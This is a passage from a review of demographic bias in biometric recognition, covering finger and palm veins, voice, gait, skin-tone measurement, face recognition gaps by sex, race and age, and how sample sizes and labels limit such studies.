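SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the individual scores in each group. The published formula has a minus sign under the root, but the reported results match a plus sign. The largest Z for sex was 0.63 for mated comparisons and 0.76 for non-mated ones. For age, the largest values were about 0.3. Drozdowski and colleagues concluded that none of the differences was statistically significant.

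The calculation cannot support that conclusion. A significance test checks whether a difference between averages could be due to chance by dividing the difference by the standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Drozdowski and colleagues instead divided by the spread of the individual scores, which stays about the same regardless of sample size, so their Z measures the size of a difference but not how certain it is.

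If the scores are normally distributed, a Z of 0.63 means that a randomly chosen mated score from a man is higher than one from a woman about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. To reach 1.96, the usual cut-off for significance, the man's score would have to be higher 97.5% of the time. The method could therefore detect a bias only if the two groups' scores hardly overlapped, regardless of the number of participants.

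The published figures allow a more suitable test. In VERA, the dataset with the most people, the SIFT algorithm gave mated pairs an average score of 0.268 for men and 0.170 for women, with standard deviations of 0.153 and 0.105. The overall average implies that the 110 people included about 70 men and 40 women.

1. Count each person as a single observation, which is cautious because everyone supplied more than one finger.
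2. The standard error is √(0.153² ÷ 70 + 0.105² ÷ 40), or about 0.025.
3. The difference of 0.098 is about four times the standard error.

A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even allowing for the 19 combinations. Drozdowski and colleagues' own data therefore show a statistically significant difference between men and women, at least for this algorithm and dataset.

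Men had higher average mated scores in 13 of the 19 combinations, including every one that used the VERA or UTFVP datasets. But on the PLUS dataset, women scored higher with all five algorithms. For non-mated pairs, women had the higher average in 15 of the 19 combinations, which could mean more false matches between women.

A difference in average scores need not produce a difference in errors. In VERA, SIFT's average score for comparisons between different people was below 0.01, far below the average mated score for both sexes, so the errors depend on the few mated pairs with very low scores. Drozdowski and colleagues report no significant differences in verification or identification performance, but they give no error rates by sex or age. In the PLUS tables, SIFT's average mated score is higher for every age group than for all participants together, which is impossible if the tables describe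 the same comparisons.

Even a properly tested null result from these datasets would rule out only large differences between men's and women's rejection rates. If the system had never rejected any of the 40 or so women in VERA, it could still reject as many as 7% of women in the wider population. For UTFVP, which has only about 16 women, that figure is 17%.

False matches are harder still to compare. The 16 women in UTFVP supplied about 96 fingers, which form 4,560 pairs. At an FMR of one in 10,000, those pairs would produce fewer than one false match on average, so the data could not reliably distinguish that rate from one twice as high. NIST could measure gaps of tenfold or more in face recognition only because it could make billions of comparisons.

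The data on older people are even more limited, since only two of the four datasets have an age group over 60. The study did not look at race. Drozdowski and colleagues call the results preliminary and ask for larger datasets. Their suggestion that finger veins may have an advantage over faces, for which researchers have reported bias, needs much stronger evidence.

### Palm veins and palmprints

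Companies including Amazon and Alipay have adopted palm-vein recognition, but their data are private, so outsiders cannot check how accurate it is for different demographic groups. *Video-Based Palm-Vein Authentication under Challenging Conditions* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a new dataset of videos of 109 people's palms, filmed when clean, wet, dirty and warmed above 38.5°C with a heat pad. The dataset also includes each person's age, gender and self-reported race, and measurements of traits such as body fat and pulse rate.

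Across 21 recognition algorithms, the average equal error rate rose from 4.1% on clean palms to 17.4% on dirty ones. In a comparison of accuracy across ten demographic and physiological traits, two gaps remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, one by gender and one by body water, both on warm palms.

The correction matters because testing ten traits under four conditions would mean 40 comparisons, about two of which would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The two gaps may also have a single cause. Men have a higher percentage of body water than women on average, so a sex difference could appear as a body-water difference, or the reverse, and the two would be hard to separate with only 109 people. Yan and colleagues call the result a preliminary signal and say it indicates what to examine in a larger study.

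Dirt may matter more in practice than either gap. People who work with soil or engine oil will more often have dirty hands at the scanner, and in many places they are more likely to be men. A system could then reject men more often even if it recognised clean palms equally well for both sexes. Averaging several frames and comparing the palm region by region reduced the errors, so better software can remove part of the problem for everyone.

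Palmprint recognition uses the lines and ridges on the skin instead of the veins beneath it. As with fingerprints, small hands have finer ridges, and a child's palm outgrows its template. Uhl and Wild scanned the palms of 301 people aged 3 to 18 on a flatbed scanner and reported an equal error rate of 4.6%. That figure pools all ages, so it doesn't show at what age recognition becomes reliable. Ramachandra and colleagues used a smartphone to photograph the palms of 50 babies aged 6 to 36 hours. Neither group is large enough to measure rare errors at each age.

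### Voice

A speaker recognition system converts a recording into a template that reflects vocal pitch, the resonance of the throat and mouth, and speech habits, all of which vary with demographic traits. Men have longer vocal tracts and deeper voices on average, children's voices change as they grow, and old age can make a voice weaker or rougher. Accent and language depend on where somebody grew up, so they are rough proxies for nationality or ethnicity.

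Unbalanced training data could affect voice recognition in much the same way as face recognition. If most of the recordings come from men, a network has fewer examples from which to learn to tell women apart, and may give two different women too high a similarity score. Adding recordings of women might not close the gap completely, because traditional telephone lines remove high frequencies, which may remove more of the useful detail from higher voices.

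As with faces, testers of voice recognition should not pair strangers at random. About half the pairs would be a man and a woman, who can often be told apart by pitch alone, so the measured FMR would be lower than the rate for impostors who imitate somebody of the same sex.

The survey's lack of voice studies is weak evidence that few exist, because a survey of the biometrics literature could easily miss them. Speech researchers have their own conferences and journals, and NIST has tested speaker recognition since the 1990s in a series separate from its face, fingerprint and iris tests. ISO/IEC's report also has no chapter on voice, although its rule was to include any modality with quantitative results on demographic factors. The literature on voice is still probably larger than either document suggests.

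### Gait, keystrokes and other behaviour

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, using video or a phone's motion sensors. Age affects walking speed and stride, and body shape differs between men and women on average. Long skirts and robes complicate comparison by hiding the legs from a camera, and who wears them depends on sex, religion and country. Keystroke recognition measures how long a person holds each key and pauses between keys. Typing rhythm depends on practice and on whether people are writing in their first language, both of which can vary with age and ethnicity.

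Behaviour also changes from day to day. A person walks differently in new shoes and types differently when tired. Researchers therefore need to record the same people in several sessions. If they record everyone only once, they cannot tell whether a group is hard to recognise or just had more variable conditions.

Neither the 2020 table nor the ISO/IEC report gives error rates by sex, race or age for gait or keystroke recognition. As with voice, relevant studies may be in other fields, such as computer vision for gait and computer security for keystrokes.

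Error rates do not account for people whom these systems exclude altogether. A wheelchair user cannot enrol in a gait recognition system, and under the ISO/IEC convention this exclusion would not count towards the FMR or the FNMR.

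## Which demographic groups have been compared

Before comparing error rates between groups, researchers have to decide who belongs to which group. They can do this in several ways for each covariate, and different methods can put the same person in different groups.

### Where the labels come from

| Covariate | Source of the label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | passport, visa or police record | may not match the person's gender or current appearance |
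| Sex | annotator looking at a photograph | relies on hair, beards and make-up, which also affect recognition |
| Race | self-report | categories differ between countries |
| Race | police officer or annotator | records how somebody looks to another person |
| Race | country of birth | mislabels migrants and minorities |
| Skin tone | rating scale | depends on the rater and the picture |
| Skin tone | colour meter | requires the person to be present |
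| Age | date of birth | also requires the date of the photograph |
| Age | annotator or software | misplaces people who look older or younger than they are |

Annotators' mistakes can create false differences between demographic groups. If annotators tend to label short-haired women as men, the people labeled as women will have longer hair than women in general, and an effect of hair length will look like an effect of sex.

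Researchers also usually sort people into age bands, which can hide high error rates among the oldest users. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 1% of people in their late sixties and 5% of people in their late eighties. If nine in ten of the volunteers over 65 come from the younger group, the overall rate for the band is 1.4%.

### Measuring skin tone

Many researchers prefer skin tone to race because it is a physical property that a camera might respond to. Dermatologists introduced the most common scale, the Fitzpatrick scale, in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet treatment for white patients, and added two darker types in 1988. It classifies skin by how easily it burns and tans rather than by its colour. The newer Monk scale has ten colour patches, and the rater picks the closest.

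In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) compared such labels with readings from a colour meter, which measures the lightness of a small patch of skin under standard lighting. Their 345 volunteers, 181 Black and 164 White, also chose their own Fitzpatrick type. These self-reported types explained 48% of the variation in measured lightness, while race alone explained 72%.

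Photographs were also a poor measure of skin tone unless the researchers controlled how they were taken. In pictures taken in the same office lighting but with different cameras and on different days, one person's apparent lightness varied by 38 or 39 points on average, compared with an average difference of 13 points between the Black and White volunteers. These pictures had a correlation of only 0.45 with meter readings, but the correlation rose to 0.92 when the researchers used a single camera and a grey background to correct against. Skin tone labels for photographs from the web are therefore unreliable, though labels from a controlled photo booth can be good.

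Skin tone labels that people assign by eye partly reflect the subject's race. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) measured the skin of eight people and asked more than 1,500 others to rate photographs of them. Raters of every race judged Black subjects to be darker than White subjects with the same measured lightness, by about two steps on a ten-step scale. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only eight subjects and only a few of them overlapped in lightness. But when about 1,750 people rated their own skin, White people similarly chose lighter values than Black people with equally light skin.

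Cook and colleagues also proposed their own ten-step scale, which tracked measured lightness more closely than the Monk scale did. They had derived its colours from 2,517 earlier measurements in the same laboratory, which probably gave it an advantage with similar volunteers. Even on this scale, putting the colours on a white background instead of a grey one changed people's self-ratings by about one step.

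### How the choice of label changes the result

*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known demonstration that the choice of demographic label matters. Like the 2019 experiment that paired demographically similar strangers, the study had 363 volunteers, 11 camera systems and one commercial algorithm, but it compared pictures of the same person. The researchers estimated each person's skin reflectance (how much light the skin reflects) from enrolment photographs.

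Volunteers with darker skin had slower transactions and lower mated scores, and skin reflectance predicted both better than self-identified race did. The effect on scores was smaller in the more accurate systems and almost negligible in the most accurate. The algorithm was the same throughout, so this variation must have come from how each system took its pictures. A researcher with only race labels and one poor camera would have found lower scores for Black volunteers and might well have blamed the algorithm. The reflectance results are a reason to check the lighting and exposure first.

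In 2021, Sirotin reported a follow-up with 148 combinations of camera and algorithm. For each one, his team looked for the set of personal traits that best predicted mated scores. Skin lightness was in 61% of these sets and race in 6%, and race never appeared without lightness. The 148 results aren't independent, because they come from two groups of volunteers, 422 people in 2019 and 560 in 2020. They still make it unlikely that the 2019 finding was a quirk of one algorithm.

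Howard and colleagues (2021) used a simulation to show how a study could reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They generated match scores that depended on gender, age and measured skin lightness, but not on race, and then analysed the scores as if they did not know what determined them.

| Source of the lightness values | Analyses that included lightness | Analyses that wrongly included race |
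|---|---|---|
| Colour meter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Photographs from varied cameras and days | 29.2% | 99.6% |

When skin lightness values are poor, race is a better proxy for true lightness, so the analysis selects race. This error may have affected studies that estimated skin tone from uncontrolled photographs and found that race mattered more, though the simulation can't show that it affected any of them.

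All of this evidence concerns mated scores, and so false rejections. The evidence that skin tone causes false matches is much weaker. Kotwal and Marcel report that Krishnapriya and colleagues found no conclusive link between darker skin and African Americans' higher false match rate in MORPH. NIST also found high false match rates for East Asian faces, which is further evidence against skin tone as the main cause.

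Other facial features may matter more for some errors. In *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes*, Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2021) labelled people in the Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) dataset by skin type, eyelids, nose, lips and hair, then tested an algorithm on pairs of pictures that shared a feature.

| Feature shared by both pictures | Verification accuracy |
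|---|---|
| Skin type 2 | 96.2% |
| Skin type 3 | 91.7% |
| Skin type 4 | 89.9% |
| Skin type 5 | 92.2% |
| Skin type 6 (darkest) | 93.8% |
| Narrow nose | 92.9% |
| Wide nose | 90.7% |
| Monolid eyes (no crease in the upper lid) | 88.3% |

(Type 1 scored 91.3%, but Yucer and colleagues also calculated the spread of results without it.)

Accuracy was higher for the darkest skin type than for types 3, 4 and 5, so it did not fall steadily as skin got darker. The lowest accuracy in the study was for one of the eyelid shapes. A test that divided these people into "lighter" and "darker" would have missed most of this. One annotator assigned the labels, spending 10 to 20 seconds on each person, so differences of a point or two deserve little weight.

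### Broad racial categories

Public face datasets use few racial categories, and these differ between datasets. Yucer and colleagues list the categories in the main datasets. The table shows where three people would fit in four of these.

| Dataset | Someone from Mexico | Someone from Iran | Someone from the Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH | Hispanic | no clear category | Asian |
| UTKFace | Others | Others | Asian |
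| RFW | no clear category | no clear category | Asian |
| FairFace | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian |

None of the four datasets has a category for American Indians, the group with the highest false positive rates in NIST's 2019 tests on mugshots. ("Indian" in RFW and UTKFace means South Asian.) Researchers who rely on these datasets therefore cannot check that result or test a remedy for it.

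A broad category can also hide differences among the people in it. An algorithm trained mostly on Chinese faces might do well on Chinese people and badly on Filipinos, and a single figure for "Asian" would average the two, weighted by each group's share of the dataset. Yucer and colleagues add that such groupings leave out people of mixed race and those who look less typical of their group. They recommend measuring features instead, which avoids the categories but requires someone to inspect every face.

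### Children, older adults and ageing

In face data, the effect of a person's age is easy to confuse with the effect of ageing between photos. Suppose a study has pictures of 25-year-olds taken ten years apart and pictures of 65-year-olds taken one year apart. The younger group will probably have more false non-matches, but only because their faces had longer to change. To isolate the effect of age, a researcher has to compare people of different ages over equal intervals. This is less of a problem for false matches, which involve two different people and so cannot result from one person's face changing.

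Both ageing and differences between age groups affect the recognition of children. Kotwal and Marcel describe a 2015 study by Ricanek and colleagues in which algorithms that worked on adults did poorly on children. Ricanek and colleagues attributed this to growth, which alters the bones of the face and the proportions of its parts. An operator could reduce this effect of ageing by requiring new photographs more often. But NIST also found higher false match rates for children, which more frequent photographs wouldn't reduce. An algorithm trained mainly on adults may be less able to distinguish young children from one another.

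Results on age conflict for adults. El Khiyari and Wechsler, like Klare and colleagues before them, found lower verification accuracy for people aged 18 to 30. Best-Rowden and Jain followed people through repeated police photographs and found that men had higher mated scores than women at first, but that men's scores fell faster with age. In 2020, Albiero and colleagues found no consistent relation between age and accuracy. Those of Sirotin's models that included age mostly gave lower mated scores to older people or to people far from the average age.

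Different algorithms are a more likely reason for the disagreement than different photographs. El Khiyari and Wechsler used MORPH, as did Albiero and colleagues, so photographs can't explain all of it. But the two studies are four years apart, and face recognition improved a great deal in that time. Studies may also disagree because they measure different errors. NIST found that older people are at greater risk of false matches, which is compatible with a study in which they have no more false rejections than anyone else. Kotwal and Marcel conclude that researchers still don't understand age differences well enough to agree on them.

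### Hair, beards and make-up

Face recognition usually works less well for women than for men, and researchers have spent several years testing whether the cause is women's faces themselves or how women present themselves. Early results favoured faces as the explanation. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) found that two pictures of the same woman tended to get lower similarity scores than two of the same man, while pictures of two different women tended to get higher scores than those of two different men. The gap persisted when they used only neutral expressions, only level heads or only uncovered foreheads.

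Later that year, *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (Albiero and Bowyer, 2020) controlled for how much of the face was visible in each picture. With this control, the gap in false non-match rates reversed, and women had a lower rate than men. Pictures of different women still looked more alike than pictures of different men, which could explain women's higher false match rate. A longer version, *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), reported more cautiously that the control mitigates women's higher false non-match rate.

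Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, offered an explanation for the false matches too. Men vary in facial hair and baldness in ways that women do not. In MORPH, 70% of the pictures of Caucasian men and 90% of those of African-American men showed facial hair by the researchers' count, and some of the men were bald. When only one of two strangers has a beard, they look less alike and are less likely to produce a false match. Women's pictures rarely differ in this way. Women's hair also covers more of the face, and covers it differently from picture to picture, which lowers their mated scores.

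To test this, Bhatta and colleagues made the men's and women's pictures comparable in three steps:

1. They removed every picture of a bald person.
2. They removed every picture with facial hair.
3. They matched the remaining pictures of men and women by where hair appeared in the frame.

They report that the gap then largely disappeared, for Caucasian and African-American faces and with both of the algorithms they tried.

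In a check of the software that sorted the pictures, it recognised only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African-American men as clean-shaven, compared with 81 of 100 clean-shaven Caucasian men. The figure of 90% is therefore too high. The balanced test set also left out most of the African-American men who belonged in it, and those who remained may not be typical.

Accounts of what the study found also differ. Bhatta and colleagues write that hairstyle largely accounts for the differences in both mated and non-mated scores. Kurz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On the “Illusion” of Gender Bias in Face Recognition*, say the same experiment strongly reduced the gap for mated pairs but not for non-mated pairs. Kevin Bowyer is an author of both papers.

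Kurz and colleagues went furthest in attributing the gap in errors between men and women to appearance. They used 3.3 million pictures of about 9,000 people, with software-generated labels for 40 traits such as hair colour, glasses and face shape. Because many of these traits occur together, they grouped them into 27 clusters. They then searched for combinations of traits that made the algorithm's errors most equal when men and women shared them. With the right few traits, the gap disappeared, and they conclude that it comes from social norms of appearance rather than biology.

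The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Several of the traits that narrowed the gap, such as a square face or the absence of a receding hairline, are largely biological. For one algorithm, brown hair narrowed the gap more than any other single trait, but it is unlikely to be a cause, because people with brown hair differ from others in race and age, and the search did not hold those constant. Make-up was also hard to test. It was in a cluster with lipstick and earrings, and the researchers could compare only people without those traits, presumably because too few men had them.

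When a search also tries a great many combinations and keeps those with the smallest gaps, some of those gaps will be small by chance. Kurz and colleagues required at least 1,000 mated and 5,000 non-mated comparisons in each sample. At their false match rate of 0.1%, a sample of the minimum size would contain five false matches, too few to set a threshold precisely. Most of the samples may have been far larger, and the one for brown hair had 1.7 million mated comparisons to draw on.

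Other experiments controlled for differences between images and still found a gap between men and women. Kurz and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues that kept head pose, brightness and image quality within a normal range, but did not control for hair. The algorithm still recognised men 4.86 percentage points more often than women. According to Kotwal and Marcel, Pangelinan and colleagues equalised the visible parts of the face, which reduced women's false non-matches, but women's false match rate remained higher than men's. NIST attributes most false positives to anatomical similarity between faces. Face shape may also contribute to the gap, and *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) examines whether men's wider faces give an algorithm more information.

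There is therefore fairly good evidence that hair and changes in appearance cause much of the excess in false rejections among women. Sirotin's data support this. Men had higher mated scores than women in 46% of his models when the reference picture was taken on an earlier day, and in less than half that share when it was taken on the same day, although the same-day pictures were also of high quality. Researchers still dispute whether hair explains the excess in false matches.

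A woman who is rejected because of her fringe can push her hair back and try again. False matches have no fix that simple, and men's lower false match rate may protect them less than it appears to, because an impostor can grow a beard.

### Combined groups

Kotwal and Marcel report that Sarridis and colleagues (2023) examined race, sex and age together in RFW and found a disproportionate number of errors for African women over 60 compared with Caucasians. The errors included both false matches and false non-matches, so changing the threshold could not fix the problem.

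RFW probably contains few African women over 60, so the exact error rates are uncertain. The finding that they are high is more credible, because NIST also measured very high false match rates for West African women over 65 when it tested a commercial algorithm on different photographs. Similarly, NIST's 2019 report found that in poor-quality border photographs, the excess of false non-matches among people born in Africa and the Caribbean was greater for older people.

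Combining attributes does not always make a gap bigger. Atzori and colleagues (2022) studied protected attributes, such as race and gender, together with changeable ones, such as make-up and hairstyle. According to Kotwal and Marcel, patterns in one attribute often weakened or reversed when the researchers considered several together.

| | False non-match rate, men | False non-match rate, women | Share of the men | Share of the women |
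|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 2% | 1% | 80% | 20% |
| 60 and over | 6% | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| All ages | 2.8% | 4.2% | | |

The system rejects women less often than men in both age groups but more often overall, because most of the women in this test are old. A study that looked only at sex would report a bias against women, and a developer who tried to correct it would make the system worse for men, who already have the higher rejection rate in each age group. Few of the studies of sex described so far give results by age, so it is hard to know how many of the gaps they found would remain if men and women of the same age were compared.

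### People who cannot use the system

Skin tone also plays a part in whether a system can acquire a usable picture to compare. Sirotin (2022) reported that face systems failed to do so more often for volunteers with darker skin. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) recommend testing systems on demographically varied people in realistic conditions before deployment, which would reveal such failures.

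Disabled people are probably the largest group with this problem, but the CREST review's search suggests they are almost absent from the research. Most of the available evidence comes from campaigners, courts and journalists. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) cites a survey by the charity Face Equality International of adults with facial differences, such as scars, burns or conditions that affect the shape of the face. Of those who had tried passport e-gates, 58% said the gates worked for them only sometimes, occasionally or never. This result is enough to justify a proper test, but it is not an estimate of how often the gates fail, because the survey has no comparison group and people who have had trouble are more likely to answer it.

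Checks for a live face can completely exclude some people, because some checks require a blink, which not everyone can do. Che reports that in 2025 the Supreme Court of India ordered alternatives to blink-based checks, in a ruling that concerned survivors of acid attacks among others. A newer check from the company iProov, which uses coloured light instead of a blink, had a false rejection rate of 0.14% when it earned an industry certificate in 2024. The certificate does not include separate results for people with facial differences. The overall rate could be this low even if the check always rejected a small group. If one user in a thousand had a condition that made the check fail every time, that would add only 0.1 percentage points to the rate.

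Better training data or a better camera may narrow a gap in error rates, but somebody who can't blink, hold a phone steady or place a finger on the glass usually needs another way to prove who they are. Some operators provide one. Apple lets iPhone owners turn off the requirement to look at the screen with open eyes, and the US government's Login.gov offers identity checks in person. But McConvey (2026), in *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag*, reports that the British government's digital identity office found gaps both in such alternatives and in demographic testing. Brown (2026), in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test*, adds that people must also be able to recover from a failure without help. If a blind person passes the check only after asking a stranger to aim the camera, the test still records a success.

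Transgender and non-binary people are missing because researchers often remove them from the data. Cook and colleagues excluded about 100 volunteers, around 6% of the total, from each of their 2024 skin tone studies because they had chosen "Other" as their race or had not given their gender as female or male. They didn't report how many of the exclusions were due to gender. They said the group was too small to analyse, which is reasonable for a single study, but when every study does the same, nobody collects enough people to analyse.

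There is reason to expect more false rejections for some transgender people. If someone's face, hair or beard has changed since their passport photograph was taken, an algorithm has much the same difficulty matching them as it does with a very old photograph, and such changes can happen within a year or two. Even if these people stayed in the data, the usual labels would hide the result, because a study that takes sex from documents would count their rejections as those of men or women in general. Researchers could ask volunteers about gender identity and changes in appearance, and combine the answers from several years of testing until the group is large enough to analyse.

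## How data, metrics and sample sizes limit what gets studied

To compare demographic groups, researchers need samples from enough people in each group and a reliable record of each person's group. Outside face recognition, few independent researchers have both. In 2020, Drozdowski and colleagues listed the datasets available for research on bias, and all 12 were of faces. The smallest had 946 pictures and the largest about 965,000.

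Nine of the 12 were selections from existing face collections or new labels for them. A researcher could take pictures of celebrities from the internet, sort them by apparent sex and race, and publish a balanced set without recruiting anyone. This doesn't work for fingerprints or irises, because people rarely post usable images of them and an annotator can't see a person's race in a fingerprint. It partly works for voices. VoxCeleb, a public collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube, has labels for gender and nationality.

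Guessing demographic labels from pictures makes the results less reliable. In *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (2025), Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues write that fairness tests of face software typically depend on other software to assign the labels. They show mathematically that more reliable labels give less biased and less variable estimates of fairness. Suppose face software falsely matches 0.01% of pairs of strangers in group A and 0.1% in group B, but a tenth of the pairs labelled as each group belong to the other. The tester would measure 0.019% and 0.091%, so a tenfold gap would look less than fivefold.

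Face datasets also differ in difficulty. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) uses the most difficult pairs of strangers within each ethnic group, while Balanced Faces in the Wild pairs strangers at random by default. False match rates from the two datasets therefore can't be compared.

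### Newer and artificial data

Since 2020, researchers have built some datasets for other modalities, including the database of African irises and the palm-vein videos of 109 people with self-reported race. Neither does for its modality what RFW does for faces. Comparing African irises with others would require images from another database, probably taken with different cameras. The palm-vein set is too small to measure rare errors. Other such datasets may exist.

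Artificial data could avoid the need to recruit people, and researchers know each demographic label because they choose it. It is unclear whether artificial people show the same gaps between groups as real ones. Geradts compared how groups ranked by false match rate on artificial and real faces. The correlation was 0.75 for edited photographs, where 1 would mean the same order, but the 95% interval ran from 0.36 to 0.93. For stills from security cameras, it was 0.57. Researchers can therefore use artificial faces to choose which groups to examine, but not yet to replace tests on real people.

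The real faces in this comparison came from FairFace, which doesn't record who is in each picture, so two pictures of one person could be counted as a false match between strangers. For one system, the highest group FMR was 8.7 times the lowest, and a different cut-off for removing suspected duplicates raised this ratio to 15.7.

Artificial fingerprints would be even harder to validate. A generator could produce realistic differences between groups only if someone had already measured those differences in real fingerprints. Otherwise, a bias test would mostly measure the assumptions of whoever built the generator.

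### Why some combinations get more attention

Researchers and commentators have several possible explanations for the uneven coverage, with varying support.

| Explanation | Status |
|---|---|
| Labelled data are scarce outside face recognition | documented for attack detection, probable elsewhere |
| Only some tasks have standard tools | conjecture |
| Only some public tests report results by group | documented effect on face research |
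| The press wrote about faces and race | conjecture, with mixed support |
| Privacy law restricts data | conjecture |

The shortage of labels is most evident in presentation attack detection (PAD), where researchers had to label faces by hand to study sex bias. After the CeFA dataset provided images labelled by ethnicity, most research on race in face PAD used it. But existing interest in a question can also lead people to build a dataset for it.

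Drozdowski and colleagues suggested that the existence of standard quality measures for fingerprints might partly explain why research on quality concentrated on them. The lack of a standard for faces may have made such work rarer, although Terhörst and colleagues tested four face quality scorers for bias in 2020. An ISO/IEC working group on biometrics has since examined how face quality measures vary across demographic groups, in a report by Lee, Merkle and colleagues.

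The amount of bias research on a modality seems to depend more on whether public tests publish results by demographic group than on whether such tests exist. NIST has tested fingerprint, iris and speaker recognition for years, yet there is less research on bias in each of them than in face recognition. For faces, one annex to NIST's 2019 report gave results by demographic group for 126 algorithms, and other researchers then used those figures to study how to measure fairness.

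Drozdowski and colleagues also thought press coverage might explain the attention to race. Their table lists studies of each modality in chronological order, which allows a rough check. By the survey's labels, 11 of the 13 face studies before *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit that made headlines, cover race, as do 19 of the 26 from *Gender Shades* onwards. Researchers were therefore already studying race before the audit drew press coverage.

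Press coverage better explains the growth in face research. Two-thirds of the face studies in the table date from 2018 or later, while at least eight of the ten fingerprint studies date from 2015 or earlier. But neural networks also made face recognition far more accurate and popular in those years, which would have attracted researchers even without press coverage.

Privacy law is a plausible obstacle. European law, for example, gives special protection to both biometric data that identify people and data on racial origin, and a fingerprint database labelled by racial origin would contain both. But the law also protects face data, so it can't by itself explain why faces dominate the research. It may have deterred face researchers less because they could download pictures that were already public. Drozdowski and colleagues do not list privacy law among the causes of the research gaps.

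### Strong evidence that outsiders cannot check

Operational databases are large, and their images have the flaws of everyday use. NIST also keeps its test images secret, which strengthens the evidence because developers can't train on them as they could on the public *Gender Shades* portraits.

It also prevents other researchers from repeating the work. They can't check whether police officers recorded race consistently for the mugshots, or whether one group's photographs were darker. They may also lack the algorithms, as Drozdowski and colleagues warned.

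Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) faced a milder form of this problem in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*. They needed false match and false non-match rates by group for many algorithms, at a single threshold per algorithm. Vemury and Howard (2022) say in their slides on the same work, *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, that no such data were readily accessible in 2021. NIST had published the numbers in PDF charts, so the team copied all 2,016 by hand (two error rates for each of eight groups and 126 algorithms).

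The resulting file has results at only one threshold per algorithm, so nobody can use it to check whether a gap grows at a stricter setting. It also has false match rates only within groups, not between them. Howard and colleagues ask testers to publish results at more thresholds and more between-group false match rates, in a machine-readable format. Publishing error rates would avoid much of the privacy problem because it would not expose anyone's face or fingerprint.

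Commercial products are hard to retest. For example, another team could not buy "Dingo" and repeat the test by Fatima and colleagues, because the vendors are anonymous. Even if the vendor is named, a researcher may get a newer version of the product. Studies of open algorithms on public datasets are easy to repeat, but researchers may learn little from them about the products that people have to use.

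### Three errors in 300 comparisons

Studies that outsiders can repeat usually include far fewer people. Suppose a researcher makes 300 mated comparisons and three fail. The measured false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

The researcher then splits the comparisons evenly by sex, race and age. The table uses the groups in NIST's current results, which combine two sexes, five regions of birth (a stand-in for race) and five age bands. Each interval is an exact 95% interval for one group.

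| Split | Groups | Comparisons per group | Interval with no errors | Rate and interval with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 150 | 0–2.4% | 0.7% (0.02–3.7%) |
| Sex and region | 10 | 30 | 0–11.6% | 3.3% (0.1–17.2%) |
| Sex, region and age | 50 | 6 | 0–45.9% | 16.7% (0.4–64.1%) |

With 50 groups and three errors, at least 47 groups have an FNMR of zero, and the others have rates of about 17% or more. This would happen even if the system had the same underlying error rate for every group, so a researcher who reported the worst group's rate would be reporting a result of chance.

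A researcher needs about 2,300 independent comparisons per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between FNMRs of 1% and 2%, by the usual formula at a 5% significance level. Studying 50 groups would therefore take about 115,000 comparisons. Comparing every group with every other takes even more, because it requires a stricter test to avoid false alarms.

Comparisons are often not independent, because one person can contribute several. If three of 300 comparisons fail, and the 300 came from 30 people with ten each, one person with a bad passport photograph could have caused all three failures. The evidence would then be closer to one failure in 30 people than to three in 300 independent comparisons.

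False matches are rarer, but researchers can make many more non-mated comparisons. Pairing each of 1,415 people with every other gives about a million pairs. But each person is in 1,414 of them, so one person whose face resembles many others can raise the whole group's false match rate. These pairs therefore give less information than a million pairs in which nobody appeared twice.

*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) tests statistical methods for calculating these intervals when the compared pairs are dependent. For false matches, the standard Wilson interval was too narrow when the dependence was ignored, but a version that allows for it contained the true rate about as often as it should. For false rejections, ordinary resampling methods gave intervals that were too narrow when the error rate was close to zero, as it is in good systems. Conti and Clémençon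 derive methods for measuring the uncertainty of fairness measures, because the error rates are averages over overlapping pairs.

Small samples can also make a product look fair. Fatima and colleagues judged remote identity checks using a margin that depended mainly on the number of people in each group. A smaller study would therefore have had a wider margin and probably found fewer inequitable products. Fatima and colleagues also used one margin for all of a product's groups, so a small group with erratic results could hide a real gap in a large group.

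When a sample contains billions of comparisons, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so testers also have to decide how large a gap would matter.

Weighting results by group size can't make up for missing people. Kotwal and Marcel (2023), in *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition*, note that fairness tests had not accounted for unequal group sizes, and propose a formula that gives more weight to somewhat under-represented groups. The weight falls again for very small groups, because their results may be unreliable, but under the published formula it falls only to that of a group with an ideal share of the data. In a test with four groups, one with almost no members would count as much as one with a quarter of the samples.

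### Three formulas for one number

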